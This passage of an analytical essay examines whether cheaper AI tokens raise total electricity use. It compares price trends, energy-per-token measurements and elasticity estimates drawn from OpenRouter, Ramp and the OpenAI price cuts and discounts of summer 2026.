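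*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured prices across the whole market, not just those of the cheapest models. It combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the benchmark scores gave falls of 29 to 59 per cent.

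The list prices of individual models fell by only 7 per cent a year, so almost all of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of the improvement came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but that test is weak because it applied token counts measured once, in mid-2026, to earlier months.

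The 1.7-fold and 13-fold figures differ mostly because the two studies measured different things. Zhu's figure describes all the models on sale, while Roodman and Bye's describes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that reaches the same score.

From about the middle of 2026, the average price buyers paid fell. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two indexes. One, from the data company Silicon Data, fell 54 per cent from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. The other, from the corporate-card company Ramp, covers what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, and was 48 per cent below its February peak of $1.22.

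The researchers and executives Phillips interviewed gave three reasons: price cuts, a shift to cheaper open models, and more use of agents, which reuse cached text at a low price. Caching and smaller models save electricity, but price cuts may not. The two indexes combine the effects of these causes, so they cannot show how much electricity the average token uses.

### Measurements of electricity

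Google has published the most complete company figure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini apps in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt LED uses in about a minute and a half. AI chips accounted for 58 per cent of this, other processors and memory for 25 per cent, idle machines held in reserve for 10 per cent, and cooling and other overheads for 8 per cent. The figure excludes training, the network between Google and the user, and the user's own device.

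Google also reported that the electricity used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in twelve months. It attributed a factor of 23 to changes in its models and 1.4 to better use of its machines. This is the fastest decline any company has documented, but the comparison does not hold the quality or length of answers fixed. The median also does not capture the longest requests, which may use most of the electricity.

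Independent benchmarks measure less of the system under more controlled conditions. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which follows the ML.ENERGY method, ran open models on two generations of Nvidia chips, raised the number of simultaneous requests until the system was full, and divided the energy used by the tokens generated. It counted only the chips' energy. Chips account for 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's power, so the full figure would be 1.4 to 2 times as high. Chips in a real service are seldom so steadily busy, which would raise the energy per token further.

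SemiAnalysis publishes figures for both the power a data centre must set aside for a system and the power the system draws. The first is normally higher because it includes cooling and other overheads. SemiAnalysis leaves out measurements it does not trust.

These differences make trends hard to establish. In *Energy Use of AI Inference*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues argue that many public estimates of energy use are too high because they extrapolate from small benchmarks and miss the efficiencies of large services. Comparing an old laboratory estimate with a new company figure may therefore suggest a large fall in electricity use even if little has changed.

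A yearly rate is more reliable if the method stays the same. *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, divides a model's average accuracy by its average power draw. Gundlach and colleagues cite research on this measure that found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 with the chip held constant, or about 1.8-fold a year. Because the measure uses power instead of energy, a model that takes twice as long at the same wattage and accuracy gets the same score but uses twice the electricity.

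Better chips add to this. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips do about 40 per cent more computation per joule each year. Together, the two rates reduce the electricity needed for a given level of performance about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues derived a threefold yearly gain from algorithms using prices. If electricity use falls by the same factor, the combined rate is 4.2-fold a year.

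The higher rate may be too high, since competition among sellers of open models could account for part of their falling prices. But 40 per cent may be too low for agents, whose chip capacity has grown faster than one would expect from arithmetic alone. A range of 2.5- to 4.2-fold a year is therefore a reasonable working estimate, and Google's 33-fold is an outlier from one company in one year.

### The price cut of July 2026

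On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the list price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 per cent. The price of a million input tokens fell from $1 to 20 cents, and that of a million output tokens from $6 to $1.20. OpenAI also cut the price of Terra by 20 per cent and left the price of Sol, the most powerful of the three, unchanged.

OpenAI said the cuts passed on gains in efficiency, and gave figures for two of those gains. Sol, under human supervision, rewrote the kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and other kernel work reduced the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments to improve speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The experiments raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15 per cent.

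If both gains applied in full to Luna and were independent, they would cut the cost of a token by a factor of 1.25 × 1.15, or 1.44. That would have lowered the price of a million input tokens from $1 to about 70 cents. The price fell to 20 cents, so the two gains leave a factor of about 3.5 unexplained.

Some of that may come from better load balancing, which sends each request to chips with spare capacity. OpenAI wrote that this alone had "dramatically reduced" its serving costs, but gave no figure. Load balancing saves less electricity than money, because an idle chip costs as much to own as a busy one but draws less power. Idle machines accounted for only 10 per cent of the electricity in Google's figure, so a company with similar reserves could save little more than that by eliminating them.

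OpenAI's other prices also suggest that efficiency was not the main cause. The experiments on speculative decoding improved Sol's draft model, but Sol's price did not fall. OpenAI did not say when it made the savings, and any made before launch would already have been available when it set Luna's first price three weeks earlier.

Competition is a more likely reason for much of the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper open-weight models from China had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows model prices, noted that the cut made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Luna's input price had matched that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell to a fifth of it. Willison moved a demonstration site from Flash-Lite to Luna the same day.

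With a fivefold fall in price and a 1.44-fold fall in electricity per token, the break-even elasticity is 0.23. If load balancing also doubled the number of tokens from each chip, and electricity per token fell by a further half, it would be 0.66. It would reach 1 only if electricity per token had fallen by 80 per cent, as the price did, and nothing OpenAI published supports a saving that large.

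### The break-even elasticity for AI

For the market as a whole, the same calculation compares the yearly fall in price with the yearly fall in electricity use at a given level of performance.

| Estimate of the price trend | Yearly fall in price | Break-even elasticity if electricity falls 2.5-fold a year | Break-even elasticity if electricity falls 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 0.57 | 0.89 |
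| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10-fold | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 75-fold | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 0.59 | 0.93 |

Every break-even figure is below 1, so cheaper tokens could raise energy use even if demand were inelastic. The break-even point is lowest for new capabilities, whose price falls fastest. It approaches 1 for older ones, which have lost their early premium and whose price can't fall much faster than the cost of running the model. For the lowest GPQA scores, the 1.7-fold yearly fall in price is about the same as the 1.8-fold gain in energy efficiency on a fixed chip, so $f$ is close to $g$, as it is for light.

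Most buyers do not switch to the cheapest model every time, so the price they face falls more slowly than the table assumes. But a buyer who stays with an older model also misses the newer model's electricity savings. If the logarithms of the price and electricity factors shrink in the same proportion, their ratio stays the same, and so does the break-even elasticity.

Google's 33-fold fall in electricity per prompt would change the answer. Combined with a 13-fold fall in price, it gives a break-even elasticity of 1.36, so energy use would fall even if demand were moderately elastic. However, the two figures come from different models and tasks, and many people use the Gemini apps for free, so there is no price per prompt to compare with the electricity used.

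For most of the market, the break-even elasticity is probably between about 0.4 and 0.9. British demand for light since 1930 has had an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.8, which was low enough for better lamps to save electricity. The same elasticity for tokens could still increase AI's electricity use.

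## How buyers of tokens respond to price

Economists have started to estimate the price elasticity of demand for tokens, but only for single models or small groups of models. None of these estimates measures how total use responds when prices fall across the whole market.

### Switching and new use

When a model's price falls, its sales rise because buyers use more tokens in total and because some of them switch from other models. Suppose ten models sell 10 trillion tokens each and one of them cuts its price by 10 per cent. Its sales rise to 12 trillion, of which 1.5 trillion come from the other nine models and 0.5 trillion are new. The model's own elasticity is about 2, but total sales rise by only half a per cent. If all ten models cut their prices by 10 per cent, nobody has a reason to switch. Total sales rise by 5 per cent, and the market's elasticity is 0.5.

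For models of similar size and price, the relation is

$$e_{\text{model}} = e_{\text{market}} + s$$

where $s$ is the percentage by which a one per cent price cut raises a model's sales through switching alone. The more easily buyers can move, the larger $s$ is.

Only $e_{\text{market}}$ should be compared with the break-even figure. A token that a buyer moves from one model to another would have used electricity anyway, so the move changes energy use only if the two models differ in electricity per token. It saves energy if the cheaper model is smaller. In the example, an elasticity of 2 would imply backfire at any plausible break-even figure, but the correct elasticity of 0.5 is within the likely break-even range of 0.4 to 0.9.

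### Many sellers of the same model

The most detailed estimates come from Demirer and colleagues, published in December 2025. They used price differences on the OpenRouter marketplace, where several companies often sell the same open model. They left out closed models, which cost almost the same from every seller. Each of their 32,539 observations is the number of tokens that one company processed with one model on one day. They related the logarithm of that number to the logarithm of the price, controlling for each seller's speed, its delay before the first token and the longest text it accepts.

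| What the estimate holds constant | Price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on each date, and each seller's version of the model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimate of 0.55 is probably too low. Better models cost more and also sell more, which hides part of the effect of price. Comparing each model only with itself removes this problem and doubles the estimate. The estimate of 1.11, which Demirer and colleagues prefer, also controls for lasting differences between sellers, such as a reputation for reliability, so it depends on sellers that enter or leave the market or change their prices. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so it does not establish that demand is elastic, even for one seller's version of one model.

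Some of this response may come from software rather than from buyers. A developer on OpenRouter can choose a seller or let the marketplace's routing software choose one partly by price. When a seller cuts its price, the software may send it more requests without any developer deciding to switch.

An elasticity of 1.11 is low for sellers of an identical product, whose customers could switch easily. Firms seem to change suppliers slowly. Demirer and colleagues found in data from Microsoft's Azure cloud that about half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of those using several put more than 90 per cent of their tokens through one model.

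Since the market's elasticity must be well below 1.11, they concluded that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They did not rule it out in the long run, because firms take time to decide whether and how to use language models, and a year of falling prices may raise demand more than a short-lived discount.

Their threshold for the paradox was an elasticity of 1, which is right for total spending but probably too high for energy. If half of the 1.11 came from switching, the market's elasticity would be about 0.55. A price cut would then reduce total spending but could raise electricity use, since 0.55 is above the lower break-even figures.

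Demirer and colleagues also tracked daily use around the launch of new models, which gives some direct evidence on switching. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the tokens it gained were almost one for one tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, took little use from the other leading models, and total use on OpenRouter grew along with it. Cheap models may therefore attract more new use than strong ones. But the comparison has no control group, and a single large developer joining OpenRouter in the same week could produce the same pattern.

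### Groups of models

List prices of individual models change so rarely that they are hard to use for estimating demand. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that changes in models' own prices over time made up only 0.02 per cent of all price variation between August 2025 and February 2026. Lisk therefore grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones, and tracked each product's average price and sales over 27 weeks. A product's average price also changes when a model joins it or when buyers shift between its models.

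Lisk's main estimate of the elasticity is 0.78. OpenRouter's records do not include tokens that developers buy elsewhere or decide not to buy, so Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice OpenRouter's sales. The estimate is 1.10 if the market is 1.5 times OpenRouter's sales and 1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the model gives the implausible result that higher prices increase sales.

These are again elasticities for one product among many. Lisk's equation also implies a figure for all 20 products together. In a model of this type, if every price falls by one per cent, total sales rise by

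$$e_{\text{market}} = |\alpha| \cdot s_0$$

per cent, where $\alpha$ is the estimated effect of price on a product's share and $s_0$ is the share of the market outside OpenRouter. With Lisk's main values of 0.211 and 0.5, the result is 0.11, about a seventh of the elasticity for a single product. The other two workable versions give 0.07 and 0.08.

Lisk's data contain no information on market elasticity, because the assumed market grows in step with OpenRouter's sales every week and the outside share therefore never changes, whatever happens to prices. The estimate of 0.11 follows from the form of the equation and only illustrates how far the two kinds of elasticity can differ. If the market elasticity really were near 0.1, cheaper tokens would save electricity almost everywhere.

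The same data do show that use can grow very fast without price cuts. Weekly tokens on OpenRouter tripled in the six months that Lisk studied, from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion, while the list prices of individual models hardly changed. New models, new developers and new uses must account for most of that growth.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, citing the heavy use of expensive models such as Claude Sonnet. It also reports that some very cheap models attracted so many new tasks that total token use rose. However, comparing cheap and expensive models has the same weakness as the 0.55 estimate, because the expensive ones are usually better.

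### The discounts of summer 2026

For a few weeks in 2026, buyers on OpenRouter got price cuts far larger than any in these studies. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, OpenAI's Luna and Terra models were half price on the marketplace from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI also cut its own prices on 30 July, so from that day, with both reductions, Luna cost a tenth of its launch price and Terra 40 per cent.

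OpenRouter compared average daily tokens during the discount with the average from 8 to 26 July. The elasticity in the table is the logarithm of the factor by which tokens rose, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. The last column first divides the factor for tokens by the same factor for Sol, which had no discount.

| Model | Price from 30 July (launch = 100) | Rise in daily tokens | Implied elasticity | Implied elasticity after allowing for Sol's growth |
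|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10 | 13.8-fold | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Terra | 40 | 5.6-fold | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| Sol | 100 | 1.11-fold | – | – |

For the first three days, both models cost half their launch price. Using that price for those days raises the implied elasticities to about 1.3 for Luna and 2.0 for Terra.

All these elasticities exceed 1, and OpenRouter's title mentions the Jevons paradox, but each one is for a single model and was measured in conditions that made switching between models unusually attractive. Luna and Terra's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points, from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Other companies' models lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from competitors.

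OpenRouter interprets this as business taken from rivals, but changes in share are poor evidence of switching. Even if every extra token had been new and nobody had switched, the larger total would have cut every other model's share by about 7 per cent of its previous level. Competitors lost about 6 per cent of their previous share, and OpenAI's other models lost about 30 per cent. Switching within OpenAI's range is therefore clear, while switching from competitors is plausible but unproven.

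Total tokens are more informative. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share of the marketplace rose 1.75-fold, from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, so the total on OpenRouter rose by less than 15 per cent. At the growth rate in Lisk's data, it would have risen by about 12 per cent without any discount. The extra Luna and Terra tokens amounted to about 8 per cent of the earlier total. New use could account for all of them or almost none, depending on how fast the rest of the marketplace would have grown without the discount.

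Some of the tokens may also have moved to OpenRouter from other providers. The list-price cut applied everywhere, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) announced matching prices on Amazon's cloud the same day, but the additional 50 per cent discount was available only on OpenRouter. A developer who already bought Luna from OpenAI or Amazon could halve the bill by switching to OpenRouter, which would record the switch as growth.

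Luna and Terra had also been on sale for only 18 days when the discount began. Developers usually need time to test a new model and build it into their software, so use of both models might have grown without a price cut. OpenRouter treats Sol as a control because it launched on the same day as the other two, but some of Sol's buyers probably moved to the discounted models. Without that loss, Sol would have grown by more than 1.11-fold, and less of Luna's and Terra's growth could be attributed to price.

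On 15 August the discount ended and both prices doubled, but over the next six days the two models together averaged 1.38 times as many tokens as during the discount. With the elasticities in the table, Luna's tokens should have fallen by about 55 per cent and Terra's by about 73 per cent. Sol's price was also halved on 17 August, which should have drawn buyers away from both models.

Sales were higher at twice the price, so the demand curve must have shifted. For Luna, the shift would have to be about threefold. OpenRouter (2026) attributed the higher volume "mostly" to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. About 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the discounted models used them at all after the discount, and 18 per cent used them at least as heavily as before.

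The large customers might have grown anyway, in which case some of the growth during the discount also had nothing to do with price. Or the discount may have persuaded them to build products on these models, and they stayed when it ended. A price cut would then have a larger and longer-lasting effect than the elasticities imply. Six days of data are too few to tell which explanation is right, and OpenRouter noted that the last day may be incomplete.

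### Prices and spending across companies

Records of what companies spend on all their AI suppliers avoid some of these problems, because a switch from one model to another leaves the total number of tokens unchanged. They are also easy to misread. For example, an index from Silicon Data measures the price and mix of the tokens that people buy, not how many they buy, according to the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026). If the index doubles, the average token costs twice as much, perhaps because buyers have moved to stronger models. Fortune (2026) used this index to report in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, which Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called "Jevons paradox in action".

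The corporate-card company Ramp records actual payments. Its economist Ara Kharazian wrote in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent between March and September 2026. Volume was rising, but Kharazian doubted that it would rise enough to keep total spending up. It did in October, when AI spending rose 1.65 per cent to a new peak, while the average price fell 21 per cent in a month (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

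If the two figures cover the same purchases, businesses used about 29 per cent more tokens. Attributing the whole increase to price gives an elasticity of 1.07. If use would have grown even at unchanged prices, the true elasticity is lower, and the table gives estimates for several rates of that growth.

| Monthly growth in tokens if prices had not changed | Implied price elasticity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.07 |
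| 5% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.30 |

The results run from below the break-even range of 0.4 to 0.9 to above it, so the answer depends on a growth rate that nobody has measured. A rate of 20 per cent a month is plausible, since weekly tokens in Lisk's data grew at about that pace while list prices barely changed. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) found that a typical firm's AI spending grows by 23.6 per cent a month in its first year, slowing to 6.8 per cent by the eighteenth month. Many firms are still new to AI, so their use would grow for a while even if prices stayed the same.

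The average price in this calculation also depends partly on buyers' choices, because it falls when they move to cheaper models. Kharazian attributes recent declines mainly to price cuts on models of all kinds. As evidence, he reports that the share of a firm's AI spending that went to frontier models (the most capable and expensive ones) rose from 25 per cent after its first month to 64 per cent by its twenty-first.

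### Budgets

A company that always spends a fixed token budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, because halving the price doubles the tokens it can buy. That is above every break-even figure for the market except the one for Google's unusually large efficiency gain. Some companies seem to have reached the limits of their budgets. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, and its president questioned whether the spending was worth it.

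Until then, many companies had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Price probably had little influence on this use. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta then shut down the leaderboards that ranked employees by tokens used, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Other companies made cheaper models the default for their staff.

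These measures make companies more sensitive to price, so an elasticity measured in early 2026 could be out of date by the end of the year. But much of the new sensitivity affects which model companies choose. Anthropic's Fable 5 launched at about $10 per million tokens, twice the price of Sol. In its first month it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Kharazian took this to show an upper limit on what businesses will pay, but a company that buys Sol instead of Fable 5 may not use fewer tokens.

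Budgets do not stay fixed either. Among the 1 per cent of firms that spend most, median monthly spending per employee fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, then reached $10,200 in October. Ramp warns that this group is small and its figures volatile, but it matters most because 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from business customers in Ramp's records. A market elasticity for businesses therefore largely reflects how a few hundred or a few thousand technology and finance firms respond to price.

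The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month. A further price cut would save it only a few dollars per employee, so something other than price presumably limits its use, possibly staff time. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly business tokens fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Employees still start and supervise most of the work, and cheaper tokens do not give them more time to do so.

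### Subscribers and free users

Many people who use language models don't pay per token. A ChatGPT subscriber pays a monthly fee and can use the service up to a quota. Until the quota runs out, the next token is free, much as light is free to a tenant whose rent includes electricity. When OpenAI cut its token prices in July 2026, it left subscription prices and quotas unchanged, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*. The 80 per cent cut in Luna's token price therefore did not change what subscribers paid.

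Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) explain in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* why sellers offer such plans. Sellers cannot see how much each customer values tokens, so they offer a menu of token budgets and let customers pick the one that matches their expected use. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer versions of this menu. A customer who reaches a plan's limit may buy the next larger plan or start paying by the token. Price affects the decision to use more only at that point.

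People who use AI for free are even less exposed to the price per token. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, 54 per cent more than a year earlier, although most of the tools remained free or nearly free. The estimate measures value, not token use, but cheaper tokens can explain little of the increase when users were not paying for tokens.

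The market's elasticity is an average over all these users, weighted by tokens. If half of all tokens go to people who face no price per token and the other half to buyers with an elasticity of 1.1, the average is 0.55. Sellers can still pass on lower costs by raising quotas or giving free users a stronger model, and use may then rise without any change in price. An estimate based only on posted prices would miss this response.

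OpenAI may move its business customers away from token prices too. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like them to pay for completed work instead, Roytburg reports. Their demand would then depend on the price of a finished task, and the cost of tokens is only part of that price.

### What a market estimate would need

Fouquet and Pearson could estimate the elasticity of demand for light because they had national totals for all fuels. When a household replaced tallow candles with gas, the loss of candlelight offset part of the gain in gaslight in those totals. Figures for Luna alone leave out any such offset, as figures for gas alone would. Fouquet and Pearson also had three centuries of data, whereas Demirer and colleagues' price records for tokens begin in July 2023.

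A comparable estimate for AI would start from a count of all tokens, including those that people use through subscriptions and free services or on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and nearly half of its tokens go to programming, so its totals don't represent the whole market.

Estimating the elasticity of demand for tokens requires a price that means the same thing from one year to the next. A lumen-hour was the same amount of light in 1900 as in 2000, but a token from a 2026 model can do work that no 2023 model could. According to Ramp, businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. On OpenRouter, the average price paid per token was roughly constant over that period. If the same was true for Ramp's customers, the number of tokens they bought also rose about 13-fold. Roodman and Bye's price index, which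 fell 13-fold a year, then implies an elasticity of 1.0, and Zhu's, which fell 1.7-fold, implies 4.8. The average price paid can't be used to calculate an elasticity because it barely changed. The two estimates also wrongly credit price with the growth that came from better models.

Solving that last problem requires price changes that are unrelated to demand. A marketplace or a large seller could create them by giving randomly chosen customers a discount on every model for a year, then compare their total use with that of the other customers. Discounting every model would give customers no reason to switch between them. The researchers would also have to track what the same customers bought elsewhere, or they would again mistake a switch between sellers for new use. A year would give companies time to start new projects, which a 19-day discount does not.

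Finally, the estimate would have to weight tokens by the electricity they use. If a discount leads a company to replace a large model with a small one and send it three times as many tokens, the company's electricity use may still fall.

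## Why one task uses more tokens, and whether demand can saturate

People use light directly, but a token is only an input to a task, and the designers of an AI product decide how many tokens each task gets. Cheaper tokens can therefore raise token demand by increasing both the number of tasks people request and the number of tokens each task uses. If tokens per task rise faster than electricity per token falls, the same number of tasks will use more electricity.

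### How a product comes to use more tokens

Suppose a firm uses a language model to answer customer complaints. The figures here are invented, but the steps are common. At first the model reads the complaint and a page of instructions and writes a 200-token reply, using about 1,000 tokens in all. When tokens become cheaper, the firm adds the customer's history and its refund policy to every request, which brings the total to 10,000. It switches to a reasoning model, which generates 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each answer. Then it has the model draft three replies and picks the best, which brings the total to 36,000. It lets the model look up orders in the firm's databases, so each draft takes five calls instead of one and the total reaches about 180,000. Finally, a second model checks the drafts against the same documents, which adds 30,000.

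The customer still gets a 200-token reply, but the firm has used 210,000 tokens instead of 1,000. At $1 per million tokens, the reply costs 21 cents. At ten times that price it would cost $2.10, and the firm might have kept the simple version. If so, the tenfold fall in price has raised tokens per task 210-fold, an elasticity of 2.3, with no increase in the number of complaints.

Tool use can add the most, because an agent resends its history at every step. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the pattern as a loop of reasoning, tool use and self-correction in which every cycle consumes tokens. If an agent starts with $c$ tokens of instructions and documents, and each step adds $a$ tokens to the history, then over $n$ steps it reads

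$$T = nc + \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With $c = 5{,}000$ and $a = 1{,}000$, ten steps take 95,000 tokens and fifty take almost 1.5 million. Caching softens this. Sellers charge about a tenth of the list price for cached input, according to *The Harness Effect* (2026), and cached text also takes less electricity to process. Token counts for agents therefore exaggerate the growth in both cost and energy.

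### Tokens per request and per task

Published measurements mostly cover single requests to a model. *State of AI* reports averages for OpenRouter traffic, and *SensingAgents* (2026) reports figures for agents that work out what a person is doing from motion-sensor readings.

| Workload | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average request, early 2024 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,650 |
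| Average request, late 2025 | 6,000 | 400 | 6,400 |
| Typical coding request, 2025 | over 20,000 | – | over 20,000 |
| One agent classifying one sensor sample, 2026 | – | – | 15,000 |
| Group of agents classifying one sensor sample, 2026 | 49,400 | 12,600 | 62,000 |

The longer replies come mostly from hidden reasoning. By late 2025, reasoning models handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens. If they also wrote half of the replies, and other replies still averaged 150 tokens, a reasoning reply averaged about 650 tokens, more than four times as long. This estimate is an average, and hard problems use far more tokens.

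A coding job uses more tokens than a single coding request because an agent may make dozens of requests before it finishes. Fifty requests of 20,000 tokens each would use a million tokens. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in *The Harness Effect*, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents uses about 15 times as many. A group therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and the ratio is almost the same in the sensor system. In that system, the agents that read the sensors used 60 per cent of the tokens, a debate among agents used 21 per cent and the final decision used 19 per cent.

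Tokens per request on OpenRouter grew nearly fourfold in a little under two years, or about twofold a year. Electricity per token at a given level of performance probably fell 2.5- to 4.2-fold a year, so the average request may well have used less electricity in late 2025 than in early 2024. This doesn't account for any increase in the number of requests per task, and nobody has published that figure for the whole market.

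It is also unclear whether lower prices caused the growth. *State of AI* found that programming drove most of the increase in prompt length from spring 2025, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly flat. Because tokens became cheaper for everyone, coding models that could make use of a whole codebase are a more likely cause than price alone. Company averages have the same problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew 450 per cent. Price alone would explain that growth only if the elasticity were 2.5, but Bain's analysts attribute the growth to upgrades to better models and agents that can do harder tasks.

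### The structural Jevons paradox

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, built an economic model of this kind of redesign and called its result a structural Jevons paradox. Developers in the model buy tokens and sell finished services. Each one chooses how complex to make its product: how long the model reasons, how much context it reads and how many tools it calls. A later revision of the paper writes the benefit of complexity, $h$, and the tokens per unit of output, $\tau$, as

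$$h(d) = 1 + \phi d^{\nu}, \qquad \tau(d) = 1 + \xi d$$

where $d$ is complexity, $\phi$ and $\xi$ are positive constants, and $\nu$ lies between 0 and 1. Each addition to complexity is worth less than the one before but costs the same number of tokens. A developer keeps adding until the next addition would cost more than it earns, and a lower token price moves that point outwards. If it moves far enough, tokens rise by more than the price fell and total spending goes up.

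Zhang and Zhang simulated a market in which the token price suddenly halves. Reasoning depth rose by 45 per cent, context by 38 per cent and tool use by 25 per cent, and the price elasticity of demand for tokens was 1.42. They wrote that the experiment "empirically validates" the paradox, but they did not measure how any real developer responds to price. They assumed the shape of the benefit and chose parameters to match the industry in 2024 and 2025.

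The assumed shape largely determines the answer. When products are already complex, the best choice under the revised equations is to spend a fixed share of revenue on tokens. Tokens per unit of output then have an elasticity of 1, as light does in Tsao and colleagues' constant-share equation. Greater complexity also raises output, which adds $\nu$, so total demand has an elasticity of $1 + \nu$. This is above 1 for every permitted value of $\nu$, provided the price of the finished service does not fall.

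In the simulation, redesign plays a smaller part than the paradox's name suggests. If tokens rise linearly with complexity, the reported changes can raise tokens per unit of output by at most 45 per cent, an elasticity of 0.54. Redesign alone would therefore have reduced spending, and the rest of the response must have come from developers producing more. The elasticity of 1.42 is ambiguous. If changes are measured against starting values, halving the price raises token use by 71 per cent and cuts spending by 14 per cent. If they are measured against midpoints, as is common in economics for large changes, token use rises to 2.8 times its starting level and spending rises by 40 per cent. Zhang and Zhang report that spending rose, so they presumably used midpoints.

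Their revision also estimates demand from OpenRouter data. A one per cent price cut raises a typical model's share of tokens by about 0.7 per cent, and their other methods give estimates of up to about 2 per cent. The whole market's elasticity should be lower than a single model's, so a market elasticity of 1.42 is plausible only if the single-model figure is near the top of that range.

The paper's paradox is about spending, but it also applies to energy use as long as electricity per token falls no faster than the price per token.

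### Where demand might stop growing

Waking hours, brightness and floor area limit how much light people can use, and British demand began to level off once evening light had become a necessity.

The nearest equivalent for AI is how much people can read. At 250 words a minute, a person reading for eight hours could get through about 160,000 tokens. The average OpenRouter request has 15 input tokens for each output token, so generating that much text would use about 2.6 million tokens in total. At $1 per million tokens, roughly the average price in autumn 2026, the median firm in Ramp's records buys 0.8 million tokens per employee each working day. Among the 1 per cent of firms that spend most, the median is about 490 million. Attention may limit use at the median firm, where employees have other things to do, but the heaviest users already generate far more output than people could read.

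Someone may still be liable for an agent's errors. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds the expected cost of errors to the cost of inference, and argues that for contracts and payments this liability far exceeds the cost of computing. If a faulty contract costs $10,000 and one in a hundred is faulty, the expected loss is $100 per contract, and cutting the token bill from $1 to 10 cents will hardly change how many contracts a firm hands to an agent. But liability can also raise the number of tokens used per contract, since spending another $10 on checks that halve the error rate would reduce the expected loss by $50.

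Using more models for such checks may add little information. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, used as judges, gave about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The paper also explains why cheap checking might spread. A firm that reviews a tenth of its transactions against three criteria could review all of them against twenty, which would multiply the number of checks 67-fold. Whether firms do so depends on whether the extra checks find anything, and on the cost of preparing evidence and handling exceptions.

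Demand for better models may level off before demand for tokens does. *State of AI* shows heavy use of models well below the frontier. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash processed about two thirds as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a thirteenth of the price, and open models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. A cheap model is evidently good enough for many tasks. People who use cheap models could still use more tokens if prices fell, but smaller models would usually need less electricity per token.

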